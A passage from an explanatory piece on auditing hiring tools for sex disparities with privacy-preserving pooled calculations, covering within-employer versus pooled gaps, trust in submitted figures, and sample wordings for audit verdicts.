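The dissimilarity index requires one more masked number from each employer in the second round, equal to half the absolute difference between its share of the women and its share of the men. These numbers are 0.202 for A, 0.179 for B and 0.024 for C, and their sum, 0.405, is the index.

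The Boston system shows that organisations will take part in this kind of calculation. Each company masks its pay totals with random numbers, then sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party gives the university only the sum of the random numbers. The 2025 results cover 125,000 employees at 101 organisations.

Average pay can be divided into a within-site part and a composition part, just as selection rates can, but a reader can't tell from the university's announcement how much of the 12-cent gap arises within employers. The gap was 21 cents in 2023. Men's average performance pay fell sharply between the two years, but participation is voluntary, so the two pooled figures don't show whether a change in which employers took part also contributed to the change in the gap.

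Adding the split would require some redesign, because companies would have to return for a second round. In *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018) explain that companies can submit their data once and then go offline, which makes participation easy. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that the organisers cannot change the questions once a session has begun, so they would have to plan the second round in advance. Using the weights of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test would take only one round, because each site can calculate them alone. This gives a different average of the site gaps, so the report would have to name the weights.

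A reader of such a report has to take on trust several things that a regulator could check with a full table. One is that the organisations running the calculation do not combine the data they hold. In Boston, the university and the council could uncover a company's figures by doing so. Lapets and colleagues consider this acceptable because neither has an incentive to do it, and Himmelsbach and colleagues note that both would risk legal liability and damage to their reputations.

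The reader also has to trust the sites' figures. Companies in Boston can correct a submission while the session is open, but Lapets and colleagues warn that an individual mistake irreversibly affects the overall result and is often impossible to correct. If B entered 80 selected men instead of 180, women would appear to lead by 5.2 points in the pool instead of trailing by 11.4. The within-site part would be 10.7 points in women's favour, and one employer would be outside the tolerance. The auditor might find these figures suspicious, but couldn't tell from them which employer was responsible or that the cause was a typing error. Proofs that each count lies within a valid range wouldn't catch the error either.

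A regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting the original records of a few randomly chosen sites. The public report should disclose whether anyone did so and who ran the calculation.

### Wording the verdict

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors state an overall conclusion and publish the guidelines they used to reach it. Without such guidelines, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or ethnicity of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A verdict of "passed" alone is particularly unhelpful when site and pooled results can differ.

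The following versions describe what the auditor observed, how certain the finding is and what it depends on. The first assumes that each of the three employers had 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants and kept its original selection rate.

**Equal at both levels:**

> The tool selected women and men at equal rates at each of the three employers and across all applicants (45% of each group). At every employer and in the pool, the 95% interval for the gap lies within the five-point tolerance. The pooled rates are equal because women and men applied to each employer in the same proportions. Selection rates differ between employers, so a pooled gap could appear if that changed.

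The last sentence matters because someone might otherwise use the result to clear the tool for a different set of employers.

**Equal at sites only**, for the original three employers:

> The tool selected women and men at equal rates at each of the three employers. Across all applicants, it selected 38.6% of women and 50.0% of men, an impact ratio of 77%. The observed gap of 11.4 points arose because women applied more often than men to the employers with lower selection rates. The sample is too small to rule out an average gap of up to six points within employers. This audit did not examine why women and men applied to different employers or why the employers' selection rates differ.

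An auditor who wrote only that "the tool is fair and the gap reflects applicants' choices" would be claiming something the counts cannot show.

**Equal in the pool only**, for the two employers from earlier that selected 20% and 70% of women but 30% and 80% of men:

> Across both employers, the tool selected 50% of women and 50% of men, but at each employer it selected women at a rate 10 percentage points below men's (95% interval: 5 to 15 points). The pooled rates are equal because more women than men applied to the employer that selects more applicants, so they do not rule out a disparity at either employer.

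If the site gaps point in opposite directions, the third sentence should instead read, "The pooled rates are equal because one employer selected women at a lower rate than men and the other selected men at a lower rate than women." The within-site part would then be close to zero, so the public report would also have to give the number of employers with a gap in each direction.
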